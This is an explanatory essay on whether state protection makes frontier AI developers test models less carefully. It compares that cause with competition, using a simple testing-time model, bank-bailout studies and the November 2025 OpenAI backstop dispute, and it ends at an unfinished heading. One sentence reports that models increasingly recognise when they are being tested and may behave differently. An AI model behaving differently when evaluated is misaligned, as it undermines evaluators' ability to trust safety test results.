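# Detecting moral hazard in the safety conduct of frontier AI developers

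## What moral hazard means here, and why competition can look the same

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The idea comes from insurance. A driver whose insurer pays for every scratch has less reason to park carefully than one who pays for repairs, which is one reason insurers charge deductibles and raise premiums after a claim. Economists later applied the idea to banks. If a bank's managers expect the government to rescue it, they can take bigger risks, because shareholders keep the profits in good years and taxpayers cover part of the losses in bad ones.

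Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, raise a similar concern. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decides what safeguards it needs. Most of this work is still voluntary. Managers who believe that government will rescue their company, excuse it or absorb the costs of harm it causes have less to lose from a disaster, and so less reason to spend months trying to prevent one. This belief, called expected state protection, may rest on a law, a contract or only a guess about what politicians would do in an emergency.

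Where nobody has formally promised the relief, economists speak of charity hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the concept to AI developers. His starting point is that a government cannot credibly commit to abandoning a critical industry, or the victims of a major disaster, and that it often collects no premium for the insurance it provides in this way. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and his article argues for compulsory insurance, so he has a stake in the view that developers take too little care. (The company did not pay for the research.)

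It is hard to establish whether moral hazard has made any AI developer less careful, because competition can produce the same conduct. A developer that cuts its testing short may expect a rescue if things go wrong, or it may fear that a rival will release first.

### What a developer might expect from the state

The most familiar form of protection is rescue from insolvency, in which the state lends to a company that cannot pay its debts, guarantees those debts or buys its shares. The dispute over a federal backstop for AI companies concerns this form. Its effect on managers depends on the terms. If owners lose their shares and executives lose their jobs, the rescue mainly protects lenders, and the incentive to take risks comes indirectly, through cheaper borrowing.

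A company can also receive help without coming near bankruptcy. Trout counts favourable government loans and contracts, which can help a critical industry recover after a shock, as subsidies. He also counts public spending on emergency containment and relief for victims, since the company that caused the harm has pushed those costs onto the public. Governments are not always generous, however. Trout took what he calls a cursory look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found that state charity was quite limited. The companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services and funds at the time, though the government ultimately got its money back.

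Forbearance, a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule or impose a penalty, is not on Trout's list but works the same way, because a fine does not deter a developer that does not expect to pay it. Forbearance matters more as governments turn voluntary safety practices into legal duties, which a few have begun to do. It is also the hardest form to observe, because it is something a regulator did not do.

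Trout names two conditions for charity hazard to arise in this industry. The possible harm must be large enough to trigger an emergency response from the state, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the state would be willing, or forced, to prop it up. He considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn of, such as AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks or AI agents that bring down critical infrastructure. He is more tentative about the second, but thinks it increasingly likely to hold because US administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical.

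Both judgments are open to challenge. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI harm across borders, also warns that state-backed compensation would leave the public bearing losses while companies keep the profits. But it doubts that a slow government response to an AI incident would do as much damage as a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crisis. Bank rescues happen partly because officials have only a weekend to decide. A government with months to decide could compensate the victims and still let the company fail. The study also finds more scholarly support for full state cover where the government takes part in the risky activity or directly benefits from it. A developer whose models the state deploys would therefore have more reason than its rivals to expect help.

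Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* gives the British East India Company in the 1770s as an example of a company too important to lose. Its collapse would have deprived the empire of trade and administrative capacity as well as money, and Britain kept it going with subsidies and protective acts. Leicht warns AI developers that overplaying their indispensability may undermine support for pro-AI policy in general. A company's claim to be too important to lose is evidence of what it would like officials to believe. Whether officials believe it and what the company privately expects of them are separate questions.

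There is also reason to expect backlash rather than protection after an AI disaster. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the US nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout points out that the more someone expects such a backlash from an AI disaster, the less likely they should think charity hazard is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that questioned 272 experts, includes one comment predicting that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" for fear of the backlash.

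It is less clear how much that fear restrains any single developer. A backlash falls on the whole industry, so a careless company bears only part of the damage and its competitors bear the rest, a free-rider problem that Trout also describes. A government can also rescue an industry first and regulate it afterwards, as several did with their banks after 2008.

### What outsiders can see

Nobody outside a company can observe what its managers expect from the state. Outsiders can observe some of what the company does:

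- how long it tested a model before release, when the developer or its staff disclose this;
- the system card, which is the report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with the release, including whether it came out on time and what it left out;
- the text of the developer's safety framework, its published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them;
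- its use policies, meaning the rules on what customers may do with the model;
- the size, seniority and turnover of its safety staff.

These are all imperfect measures of care. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but finds little evidence on how well such practices work or how consistently companies follow them, partly because so little incident reporting exists. Developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems that came up during development and how models did on internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so the time they spend testing before a public release doesn't measure the risks from a model that staff already use. Test results have also become harder to interpret, because models more often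 recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

Insurers face the same obstacle with ordinary businesses that use AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. They therefore cannot price moral hazard. Insurers can at least make disclosure a condition of cover, while a researcher or journalist studying a frontier developer has no way to require it.

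Lawyers and economists distinguish between how carefully someone does an activity and how much of it they do. A driver can cause more accidents by driving less cautiously or by driving more miles. Similarly, a developer that expects protection might keep its testing routine intact while it trains larger models, releases them more often or sells them for more dangerous uses. Measuring only testing time would miss these changes.

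### A simple model of testing time

A small model shows why a single observation cannot identify the cause. Suppose a developer has finished training and must choose how many months, t, to test before release. Each month of delay costs it k, in lost sales and in customers who sign with someone else. Without any testing, the expected harm from the model is H. Testing finds problems, quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after t months the expected harm has fallen to He^(−t). Each month removes a bit less than two thirds of whatever risk remains. The state absorbs a share s of the harm, and the developer pays the rest. The developer's expected cost is

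kt + (1 − s)He^(−t)

One more month costs k. What it saves the developer shrinks as testing goes on. The cheapest stopping point comes where the saving has fallen to the level of the cost, that is, where (1 − s)He^(−t) = k. Solving for t gives

t* = ln((1 − s)H / k)

If H = $10 billion, k = $1 billion and there is no state protection, the developer tests for ln(10), or about 2.3, months. These numbers are invented, and the argument does not depend on their being realistic.

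If the state takes on half of the harm, the developer's expected loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, and testing falls from 2.3 months to ln(5), or 1.6 months. This reduction of about three weeks is moral hazard. Testing would also fall to 1.6 months if the state did nothing but a strong rival entered the market and raised the cost of each month of delay to $2 billion. The same would happen if, with no change in state support or competition, the developer came to believe from experience with earlier models that this kind of system is half as dangerous as it had thought. An outsider who sees testing fall from 2.3 months to 1.6 can infer that the ratio (1 − s)H/k has halved, but can't tell whether s, H or k changed.

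Limited assets can have the same effect. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the $10 billion of expected harm is a one-in-ten chance of a $100 billion disaster, testing lowers the chance but not the disaster's size, and the company owns $50 billion. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss before testing is $5 billion. It too stops testing at 1.6 months, even though the government has neither promised nor hinted at help. A state pledge to compensate victims for whatever the company could not pay would not change its choice, because the company would never have paid that part. State protection weakens incentives only where it spares the developer a loss it would otherwise have suffered.

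The number of developers in this position is uncertain. Using figures from 2025, Trout judged it very implausible that the largest listed technology companies could not pay a $20 billion liability, but entirely plausible that many of the start-ups could not.

The causes of shorter testing are not equivalent for the public. At the original optimum, $1 billion of expected harm remains after testing. This rises to $2 billion if the state bears half the loss, or if the cost of delay doubles. Part of that delay cost is not a loss to society, because sales that one developer loses to another are still sales. If the developer tests less because it has lowered its estimate of the danger, the remaining expected harm is still $1 billion if the new estimate is right, but $2 billion if it is wrong. Better tools can even make shorter testing safer. If each month of testing achieves what two months used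 to, the developer stops after 1.5 months, with $0.5 billion of expected harm left. A fall in testing time therefore does not by itself prove that a developer is taking less care.

In the model, the distortion would disappear if the state charged for its protection and lowered the charge as the developer tested more. The developer would again carry the full marginal cost of risk and would return to 2.3 months of testing. A flat fee would not do this, because the developer would pay the same however much it tested. Trout notes that the US programmes that insure against terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, and cites evidence that the terrorism programme has created moral hazard among insurers. A developer pays nothing for protection that it expects without a written commitment.

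All this assumes that developers respond to their own share of the loss, which there is some reason to doubt. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, or $80 billion. His intuition is that they would not, and he concludes that limited assets are not the main distortion in the industry. If that intuition is right, it also counts against moral hazard, because someone who would not test longer with $80 billion more at stake would presumably not test less with $80 billion less at stake.

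An experiment offers weak evidence in the same direction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. The preregistered hypothesis was that a higher cap would make players more careful, but the researchers found no difference between 60% and 90%. Unsafe play was more common under the 10% cap, but after the first round that difference was not statistically significant. People playing a short game don't have to answer to lawyers and creditors as a company's board does, so the result is a reason to test for moral hazard in developers'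 conduct but only a weak reason to rule it out.

### Why competition has no fixed effect

The model represents competition through k, the cost of delay, which is usually assumed to rise with competition. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer that holds back an AI model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They also report that many of the harms fall on third parties who are not customers, and that it remains unclear whether existing liability law can make developers pay for them. Both of these also weaken the incentive to delay a release for testing.

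Trout adds that the risk of going out of business also affects how much care a company takes. He draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish companies that might fail because of an accident from those that might fail because they earn too little. A company threatened mainly by accidents may take more care than a fully solvent one would, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. A company threatened mainly by weak earnings takes even less care than its limited assets would predict. Several AI start-ups run at enormous losses and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Trout guesses that many of them worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe.

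A developer that expects the state to save it from commercial failure has less reason to panic about a rival's lead, so its cost of delay, k, may fall. If the state absorbs half of the harm and the assurance of rescue also halves k, the two effects cancel and testing stays at 2.3 months. Protection from liability for harm can shorten testing, while protection from commercial failure can lengthen it. A single bailout promise may include both, so it does not necessarily reduce testing.

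Competition can also lead firms to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that buy access to it, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm then decides how much more to add. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money, so a firm that prevents them has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Business that moves from one firm to another is no gain for the industry as a whole, so each firm invests more in safety than it would if all of them acted together to maximise joint profit. With five firms selling moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale of zero to one), a firm's profit is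 about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's total profit is, under the paper's formulas.

The result has limits that matter for frontier developers in particular. OpenAI and its peers are the providers in this model, and a provider may invest too little in safety because it captures only part of the value that its safety work creates for the firms. In an extension with several providers, competition among them lowers their fees but does not change their safety investment. Stronger competition among the firms can reduce total safety investment by shrinking the profits that fund it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk. The paper gives no grounds for saying that rivalry among frontier developers makes them safer, but it shows that the direction of the effect depends on who competes and who pays for accidents.

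Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Trout reports one study that found more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, and later work that contradicted it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also holds that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects need to be established in the particular setting. So nobody can subtract a standard amount for competition from an observed cut in testing and attribute the rest to the state.

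### Four predictions that could separate the causes

Protection and competition do differ in what they imply about who loosens, when, on which risks, and whether the change lasts.

If moral hazard is at work, developers that expect more protection should loosen their practices more than rivals in the same market that expect less. Suppose two developers each test for 2.3 months. A new competitor doubles the cost of delay for both, and both cut testing to 1.6 months. If one of them also comes to expect the state to cover half its losses, it cuts testing further, to 0.9 months. The 0.7-month gap between them measures the effect of protection if nothing else changed for only one of them. Researchers have used similar comparisons to study banks. It is hard to be sure that nothing else changed, though, because the developer that a government would least like to lose may also be the market leader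 or have the largest debts, and either could affect its testing even without state protection.

Timing offers a different kind of evidence. Loosening that comes from moral hazard should follow changes in expected protection, such as a new law, a large contract or an official's public assurance. Loosening that comes from competition should follow rivals' releases. Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment gives an idea of the competitive pattern. In exploratory analyses, the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the round before, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 in the fullest specification. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Timing is harder to interpret for real developers because they release models so often that almost any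 date is close to some rival's launch, and managers may learn of a coming contract months before the public does. More fundamentally, the same event can have both effects. When a government declares AI a matter of national strategic importance, it gives developers reason to expect protection and also intensifies the race.

Moral hazard should also make developers neglect tail risk, the risk of rare and very severe harm, more than everyday faults. The state might step in after a mass-casualty attack, but it will not compensate a developer whose chatbot invents refund policies, and customers will punish that fault whatever the state does. Trout expects competition alone to produce the same pattern, so finding it would do little to separate the two causes. Fixing errors that customers notice wins business, while work on rare catastrophes brings no dependable advantage before the next release.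 He cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout reads this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. He may be right, but the survey asked for opinions of the whole field and does not show why any company neglects those risks. Limited assets would also lead a developer to neglect the largest harms. The test is therefore more useful for ruling moral hazard out, because expected rescue is a poor explanation if a developer has become equally careless about the faults its customers complain of.

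Finally, the loosening should reverse when protection is withdrawn if moral hazard caused it. Competition or a lower estimate of the danger would not predict a reversal if the rivals and the evidence stayed the same. A developer that has honestly concluded that its models are less dangerous would have no reason to change its mind because a minister withdrew an assurance, and it could publish the test results that convinced it. A reversal would be strong evidence of moral hazard, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence against it, since a company cannot quickly rebuild a safety team that it has let go. Governments also seldom withdraw protection without changing anything else. If they do it by cancelling contracts, the developer also loses revenue. It then has more to fear from an accident, which favours longer testing, but less money to survive on, which favours an earlier release.

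## How researchers detected moral hazard in banks

If state protection makes companies less careful, they should become more careful when it ends. Economists had an unusually good chance to test this when German savings banks lost a public guarantee in 2001. Most bank rescues are hard to learn from because governments usually extend guarantees during a crisis, when loans are going bad for many other reasons, and often to banks already in trouble. If rescued banks turn out riskier than others, the reason may only be that risky banks need rescuing.

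In theory, a guarantee can lead a bank to take more risk or less. Lenders who expect their money back whatever happens have little reason to watch what the bank does with it, so the bank can take more risk. But a guaranteed bank also borrows more cheaply, which raises the future profits it would lose if it failed. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's charter value, and a bank with a high charter value has reason to be cautious. Researchers need data to determine which effect is larger.

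### The savings banks that lost their guarantee

Local governments owned Germany's 452 savings banks. Each bank took deposits and lent to households and small firms in its own area, and did not compete with the others. Public guarantees meant that a savings bank could not technically become insolvent. Private banks complained that this was unfair competition, and on 17 July 2001, after a case under European rules on state subsidies, Germany had to give up the guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) attributes the change to a decision of the European Court of Justice, while another paper that Gropp co-wrote attributes it to the European Commission. In either case, outsiders imposed the change for reasons of competition law, not because the savings banks' risk-taking had changed.

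The protection ended in stages. Debts from before 18 July 2001 kept their guarantee. New debts taken on over the next four years were guaranteed only if they fell due by the end of 2015, and debts taken on after 18 July 2005 had no guarantee. Since the data run from 1996 to 2006, the study mostly captures how banks behaved once they knew their protection was going to end.

Gropp and colleagues judged each bank's willingness to take risks by how risky its borrowers were. They used the annual accounts of 87,702 business borrowers to calculate a Z-score, a weighted sum of five ratios that cover working capital, retained earnings, profit, net worth and sales. A higher score means a safer borrower. They did not use the banks' own ratings of their customers, because a bank might have revised those after the guarantee was removed.

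After the change, the average borrower's score was 7.5% higher, allowing for differences in local conditions. The average loan shrank by €100,000, or 17.2%. The gap between the interest rate borrowers paid and the yield on five-year German government bonds widened by 46 basis points (0.46 of a percentage point). Safer borrowers would normally pay less, so this increase suggests that the banks had been charging too little for risk while the guarantee lasted.

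The banks dropped some of their riskier customers and became choosier about new ones. The average score rose by 0.49 among new borrowers and by 0.13 among existing ones. The larger increase is less convincing because new borrowers' scores were already climbing before the reform, from 2.94 in 1996 to 3.21 in 2000. Existing borrowers' scores were flat over those years and rose only afterwards.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

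Germany went into recession in 2002 and 2003, which could have made any bank more cautious. To separate the effect of the reform from that of the economy, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a similar group that was not exposed. For example, if a safety score rises by five points at banks that lost a guarantee and by three points at banks that never had one, the estimated effect of losing the guarantee is two points, because whatever caused the three-point rise presumably affected both groups.

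The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that they would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the event.

The comparison group was 877 other German banks, mainly commercial and cooperative, that had never had the guarantee. The researchers had no data on these banks' borrowers, so they measured each bank's own distance from insolvency. They added its return on assets to its ratio of capital to assets and divided the sum by the standard deviation of its returns. The result is how many standard deviations returns would have to fall to exhaust the bank's capital.

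| Measure | Savings banks, before → after | Other banks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (natural logarithm) | 3.18 → 3.68 | 4.26 → 3.62 |
| Volatility of return on assets | 0.23% → 0.16% | 0.14% → 0.29% |
| Share of funding from risk-sensitive debt | 35.8% → 32.0% | 23.1% → 22.5% |
| Bond yield spread, 12 weeks either side of the decision | 0.45 → 0.51 points | 1.08 → 1.06 points |

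The savings banks became safer, while the other banks became riskier, as one would expect in a recession. The typical savings bank's margin of safety grew by roughly 60%, and the typical other bank's shrank by nearly half. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 1.13 on the logarithmic scale, and more than half of it comes from the decline at the other banks. That part is an effect of the reform only if savings banks would have deteriorated just as much without it. Gropp and colleagues report that earlier trends were parallel, but they could not formally test this for distance from insolvency, because computing a single value takes several years of data.

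They also compared savings banks with one another. Those with the riskiest customers before 2001 had presumably gained most from the guarantee, so they should have changed most when it ended. Their borrowers' average score rose by 0.29, against 0.08 at the safer savings banks. This fits moral hazard, but banks selected for unusually low scores also tend to move back towards the average without any reform.

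The bond market offers evidence of what investors expected. Investors began to demand slightly more interest on savings banks' bonds within weeks of the decision, too soon for the recession or later regulation to explain it. The researchers read this as a sign that investors now thought default more likely. But the bonds in this comparison were already trading before the decision, so they kept their guarantee under the transition rules the paper describes. Investors may have doubted that they could collect on it promptly, or the rise may have had another cause. The change in funding is easier to interpret. Savings banks moved away from debt whose price depends on the bank's risk and towards insured deposits, while other banks' funding hardly changed.

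The results also held when the researchers left out 2000 and 2001. Savings banks might have rushed out risky loans in those years, while the case was pending, which would have made the later years look cautious by comparison. In December 2003, the savings banks' joint support fund announced that it would charge riskier members more, but this cannot explain the whole change because borrower quality had already improved between 2001 and 2003.

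This is good evidence that the guarantee had encouraged risk, because the improvement began when protection was due to end, at the banks that were losing it, during a recession that was pushing other banks in the opposite direction. The banks losing the guarantee were also small. If they had been very large, investors might have kept expecting a rescue regardless of the law, and abolishing the formal guarantee might have changed little.

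### Using regional politics to isolate expected rescue

Few protections end on a known date, so researchers usually need something else that makes rescue more likely for some banks than for others and is otherwise unrelated to how much risk they take. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics in Germany. Two similar banks in similar towns might be in different states, one where failing banks usually get help and one where they usually have to merge with a stronger bank. If the bank in the first state takes more risk, the prospect of help is a plausible reason.

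Their data covered German banks from 1995 to 2006, including the official records of which banks had been in distress and which of those had received new capital. An earlier version of the study, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), sets out the method as two equations:

chance of rescue if in distress: π = Φ(aX + bZ)

chance of getting into distress: P = Φ(γπ + cX)

X stands for the bank's characteristics, such as size and bad loans, and for the local economy. Z stands for the political and regional factors. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Dam and Koetter first used data on banks that had been in distress to estimate the chance of rescue. They then used the result to predict that chance for every bank, including healthy ones, and tested whether banks with a higher chance of rescue got into distress more often. A positive γ would mean that they did,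 which is the moral hazard effect.

Politics did predict rescues. In the 2011 version, rescues were less likely around state elections, and more likely in states that had recently rescued a larger share of their distressed banks. Conservative state governments were more likely to support troubled banks when their lead over the opposition was bigger.

In the published version, a rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue raised the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In the earlier version, the increase was from 6.2% to 9.9%. Two standard deviations is a large change. In the simplest specification of the 2011 version, it raised the chance of rescue from 38% to 89%.

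The method works only if regional politics (Z) affects a bank's risk solely by changing its chance of rescue, which is why Z is left out of the second equation. Researchers can test whether politics predicts rescues, but they can only argue for this condition. It is open to doubt here because local politicians often sit on the supervisory boards of German banks. If they press a bank to lend to struggling local employers before an election, politics raises the bank's risk directly, and researchers could mistake that increase for a response to expected rescue.

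Dam and Koetter must also assume that the rescued banks would otherwise have failed, and that managers' estimates of their chances of rescue roughly matched the equation's. The banking associations' insurance funds carried out the rescues. Politicians had some influence over these funds, but the government did not provide the money. So the study is evidence that expected rescue increases risk, but only indirect evidence about rescue by the state.

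The 2011 version also examined whether supervisors could weaken the link between expected rescue and risk. Interventions aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissals, did so. Penalties weakened it less, and warnings had no such effect.

### When protection changes the comparison group

The savings bank study, like any similar comparison, needs a group that the protection does not affect, and competition can make such a group hard to find. In *Banks without Parachutes*, Hakenes and Schnabel argue on theoretical grounds that a bank with a guarantee expands and pushes up deposit interest rates, which reduces the profits of its unprotected rivals. With lower charter values, those rivals have less to lose and take more risk.

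Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, looked for this effect in banks from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2010 working paper version used a sample of more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries, observed in 2003. The researchers estimated each bank's chance of rescue from the rating agency Fitch's assessments of how likely outside support was, counting the top rating as certain rescue and the lowest as no chance of rescue. They then calculated the market share of each bank's protected competitors.

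When that share was ten percentage points higher, problem loans as a share of a bank's assets were 0.56 percentage points higher in the main specification, a large effect compared with the average of 2.82%. This finding is less secure than the savings bank result because it comes from comparing banks in a single year, and countries differ in many ways. When the researchers compared banks only with others in the same country, the estimates were less precise and stayed statistically significant for only some measures of risk.

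A difference-in-differences study can go badly wrong if a guarantee raises risk at the protected bank's rivals. Suppose a new guarantee raises risk by two points at the protected bank and one point at its rivals. The comparison will show an effect of one point, half the true figure. If the guarantee raised risk only at the rivals, the protected bank would appear to have become safer.

In the German case, this error would have worked against the researchers' conclusion. Removing the guarantees should have relieved the pressure on other banks and made them safer, which would have hidden part of the savings banks' improvement. But the other banks became riskier, and the reform may have contributed to this because some of the risky borrowers turned away by savings banks may have gone to competitors. The savings banks' share of business lending fell from about 22% to 21% over the period. If the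 rejected borrowers made the other banks riskier, the comparison overstates the effect because it counts the same loans twice, as an improvement at the savings banks and a deterioration at the others.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel also found no evidence that protection made the protected banks themselves riskier, unless the state owned them. Private banks with a better chance of rescue tended to take less risk, which suggests that charter value influenced them more than weaker monitoring by lenders did. German savings banks belonged to local governments, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the clearest evidence of moral hazard in this literature comes from government-owned banks, and AI developers are private companies.

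### Safer ratios beside riskier assets

American evidence from the financial crisis does concern private firms. From October 2008, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 financial institutions through its Capital Purchase Program. Banks had to apply, and not all were approved. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) compared what approved and rejected applicants did next.

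In the 2012 working paper version, the sample included 521 listed institutions, of which 416 applied and 329 won approval. Duchin and Sosyura left out 17 of the largest institutions, partly because regulators had reportedly asked them to take part. The mortgage data included both rejected and accepted applications, so the researchers could distinguish a change in a bank's lending decisions from a change in who applied for loans.

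Approved banks did not lend significantly more than rejected ones, but they lent to riskier customers. Relative to rejected banks, they raised their acceptance rate by 4.9 percentage points for mortgage applicants seeking unusually large loans for their income. They also bought riskier securities and held fewer safe ones, such as Treasury bonds.

The approved banks nevertheless looked safer by their regulatory ratios. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to rejected banks, largely because the government had just given them capital. The regulatory ratios also treat assets of the same class alike, so a bank that replaces a safe mortgage with a risky one looks no weaker. But when the researchers used measures based on the volatility of earnings and share prices, they estimated that default risk at approved banks had risen by 21.4% relative to rejected banks.

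Regulators tended to reject the weakest banks, which may have had to cut back on risk anyway. Duchin and Sosyura therefore also compared approved and rejected banks of similar financial health. In another test, they used politics much as Dam and Koetter did, treating a bank's geographic connection to members of the congressional finance committees as an outside influence on approval. The results were similar.

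The most useful comparison for detecting moral hazard involves 51 banks that were approved for government capital but never took it. Their risk increased about as much as that of similar banks that did take it, so neither the capital nor its conditions can explain the increase. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that banks took approval as a sign that the government would probably protect them again. Rejected banks would have inferred the opposite, and the share of high-risk mortgages in their new lending did fall, while it rose at approved banks. The gap between the two groups may therefore reflect both more risk-taking at approved banks and more caution at rejected ones.

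All this happened within a few years of an exceptional crisis, but a later study offers some support from a longer period. Del Viva and colleagues studied American banks from 1980 to 2014 and also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking (summarised in Esade's *Risky business*).

### What these studies had that AI lacks

The savings bank study compared 452 banks with 877 others, while only a dozen AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. With so few firms, coincidence is hard to rule out. If one of six developers gained protection that had no effect, that developer would still have a one-in-six chance of showing the largest cut in testing.

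The savings banks' protection was also a legal guarantee with an end date, whereas AI developers have no general guarantee that a court could strike down. In banking, bond prices and ratings of outside support gave researchers at least a rough idea of how much protection others expected a bank to receive, but no agency publishes a comparable rating for AI developers.

Banks also have common measures of risk, which researchers can check against losses. Loans go bad often enough to show whether a portfolio was as risky as it looked, and the approved banks in Duchin and Sosyura's study later wrote off more loans. For AI developers, nobody has established how much expected harm an extra month of testing prevents, or how much a missing section in a system card adds. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare for researchers to estimate these effects from past cases.

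## What AI developers could expect from the state: the federal backstop dispute

Moral hazard requires a belief in protection. For AI developers, evidence of that belief could come from what executives and officials have said, what lenders charge, and what companies tell investors when they sell shares. Many of the relevant statements come from a November 2025 argument about how OpenAI would pay for its data centres.

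OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, later set out the figures in a letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue in 2025 was $20 billion. Warren calculated that even if revenue reached $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, the total would fall $300 billion short. (Her sum leaves out revenue before 2028, but it also leaves out all of OpenAI's other costs.)

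In March 2025 the company had also written to the White House in favour of tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit, originally meant for chip manufacturing, to AI servers and data centres. In the same letter it proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centres need. A loan guarantee works more like insurance than a tax credit does, because it pays out only when the borrower defaults, while a tax credit pays out whether a project succeeds or fails.

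### Three days in November 2025

On Wednesday 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance data-centre chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied, "Exactly." Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* describes this as an expectation that the government would provide a backstop, whereas Warren describes it as a suggestion that it could. Only an expectation would be evidence of moral hazard, and asking for a guarantee doesn't show that a company expects a rescue. A company sure of a rescue would still prefer a written guarantee because lenders would offer it lower rates, and a company that expected nothing would have even more reason to ask.

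In a podcast interview released the same day, Altman said that, given the size of AI's likely economic impact, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." This was a prediction, so it is better evidence of belief than Friar's remark. The next day he explained that he had been talking about catastrophic misuse of AI, not about building data centres or bailing out a company.

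Friar then wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and that she had meant that American strength in technology depends on both the private sector and government playing their part. On Thursday 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. That appears to conflict with the October letter, which also proposed them for grid equipment. Warren pointed out that Altman had declined a guarantee for OpenAI without rejecting guarantees for the whole industry, which would also help OpenAI.

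David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout that Thursday but promised easier permits and more power generation. The country had at least five major developers of frontier models, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place." On Friday, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans for a backstop and was not considering one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

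Any developer that had been counting on a rescue therefore had less reason to expect one by the end of the week. How much less is uncertain, because a social media post does not bind the government in a later crisis.

### Paying for data centres and paying for harm

Most of the argument was about money for data centres. Friar, Sacks and the unnamed officials were not discussing who would pay if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Altman's remark about the insurer of last resort did concern such harm, although he wrote in his post of 6 November that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. He seems to have expected the state to step in after a catastrophe without having formally promised to, which is the setting for charity hazard. His remark is not evidence that this expectation made OpenAI less careful.

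A developer could fully believe Sacks's refusal and still expect the state to compensate the victims of an AI disaster, or to treat the company that caused it leniently. It could also expect a financial rescue and still fear lawsuits. As in the earlier model of testing time, protection from commercial failure may even lengthen testing, because the developer has less to fear from a rival's lead.

Financial support could still affect safety indirectly. Cheaper debt lets a developer sign larger contracts for computing power, and the payments fall due whether or not its next model is ready. Anthropic's prospectus, which the company made public in October 2026 before selling shares, describes such contracts. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of them require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger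 defaults elsewhere and cut off access to computing. A developer with such contracts loses more from each month of delay. If it shortened its testing as a result, outsiders would probably blame commercial pressure, even if an expected government guarantee had made the contracts affordable.

### Would the government rescue a single developer?

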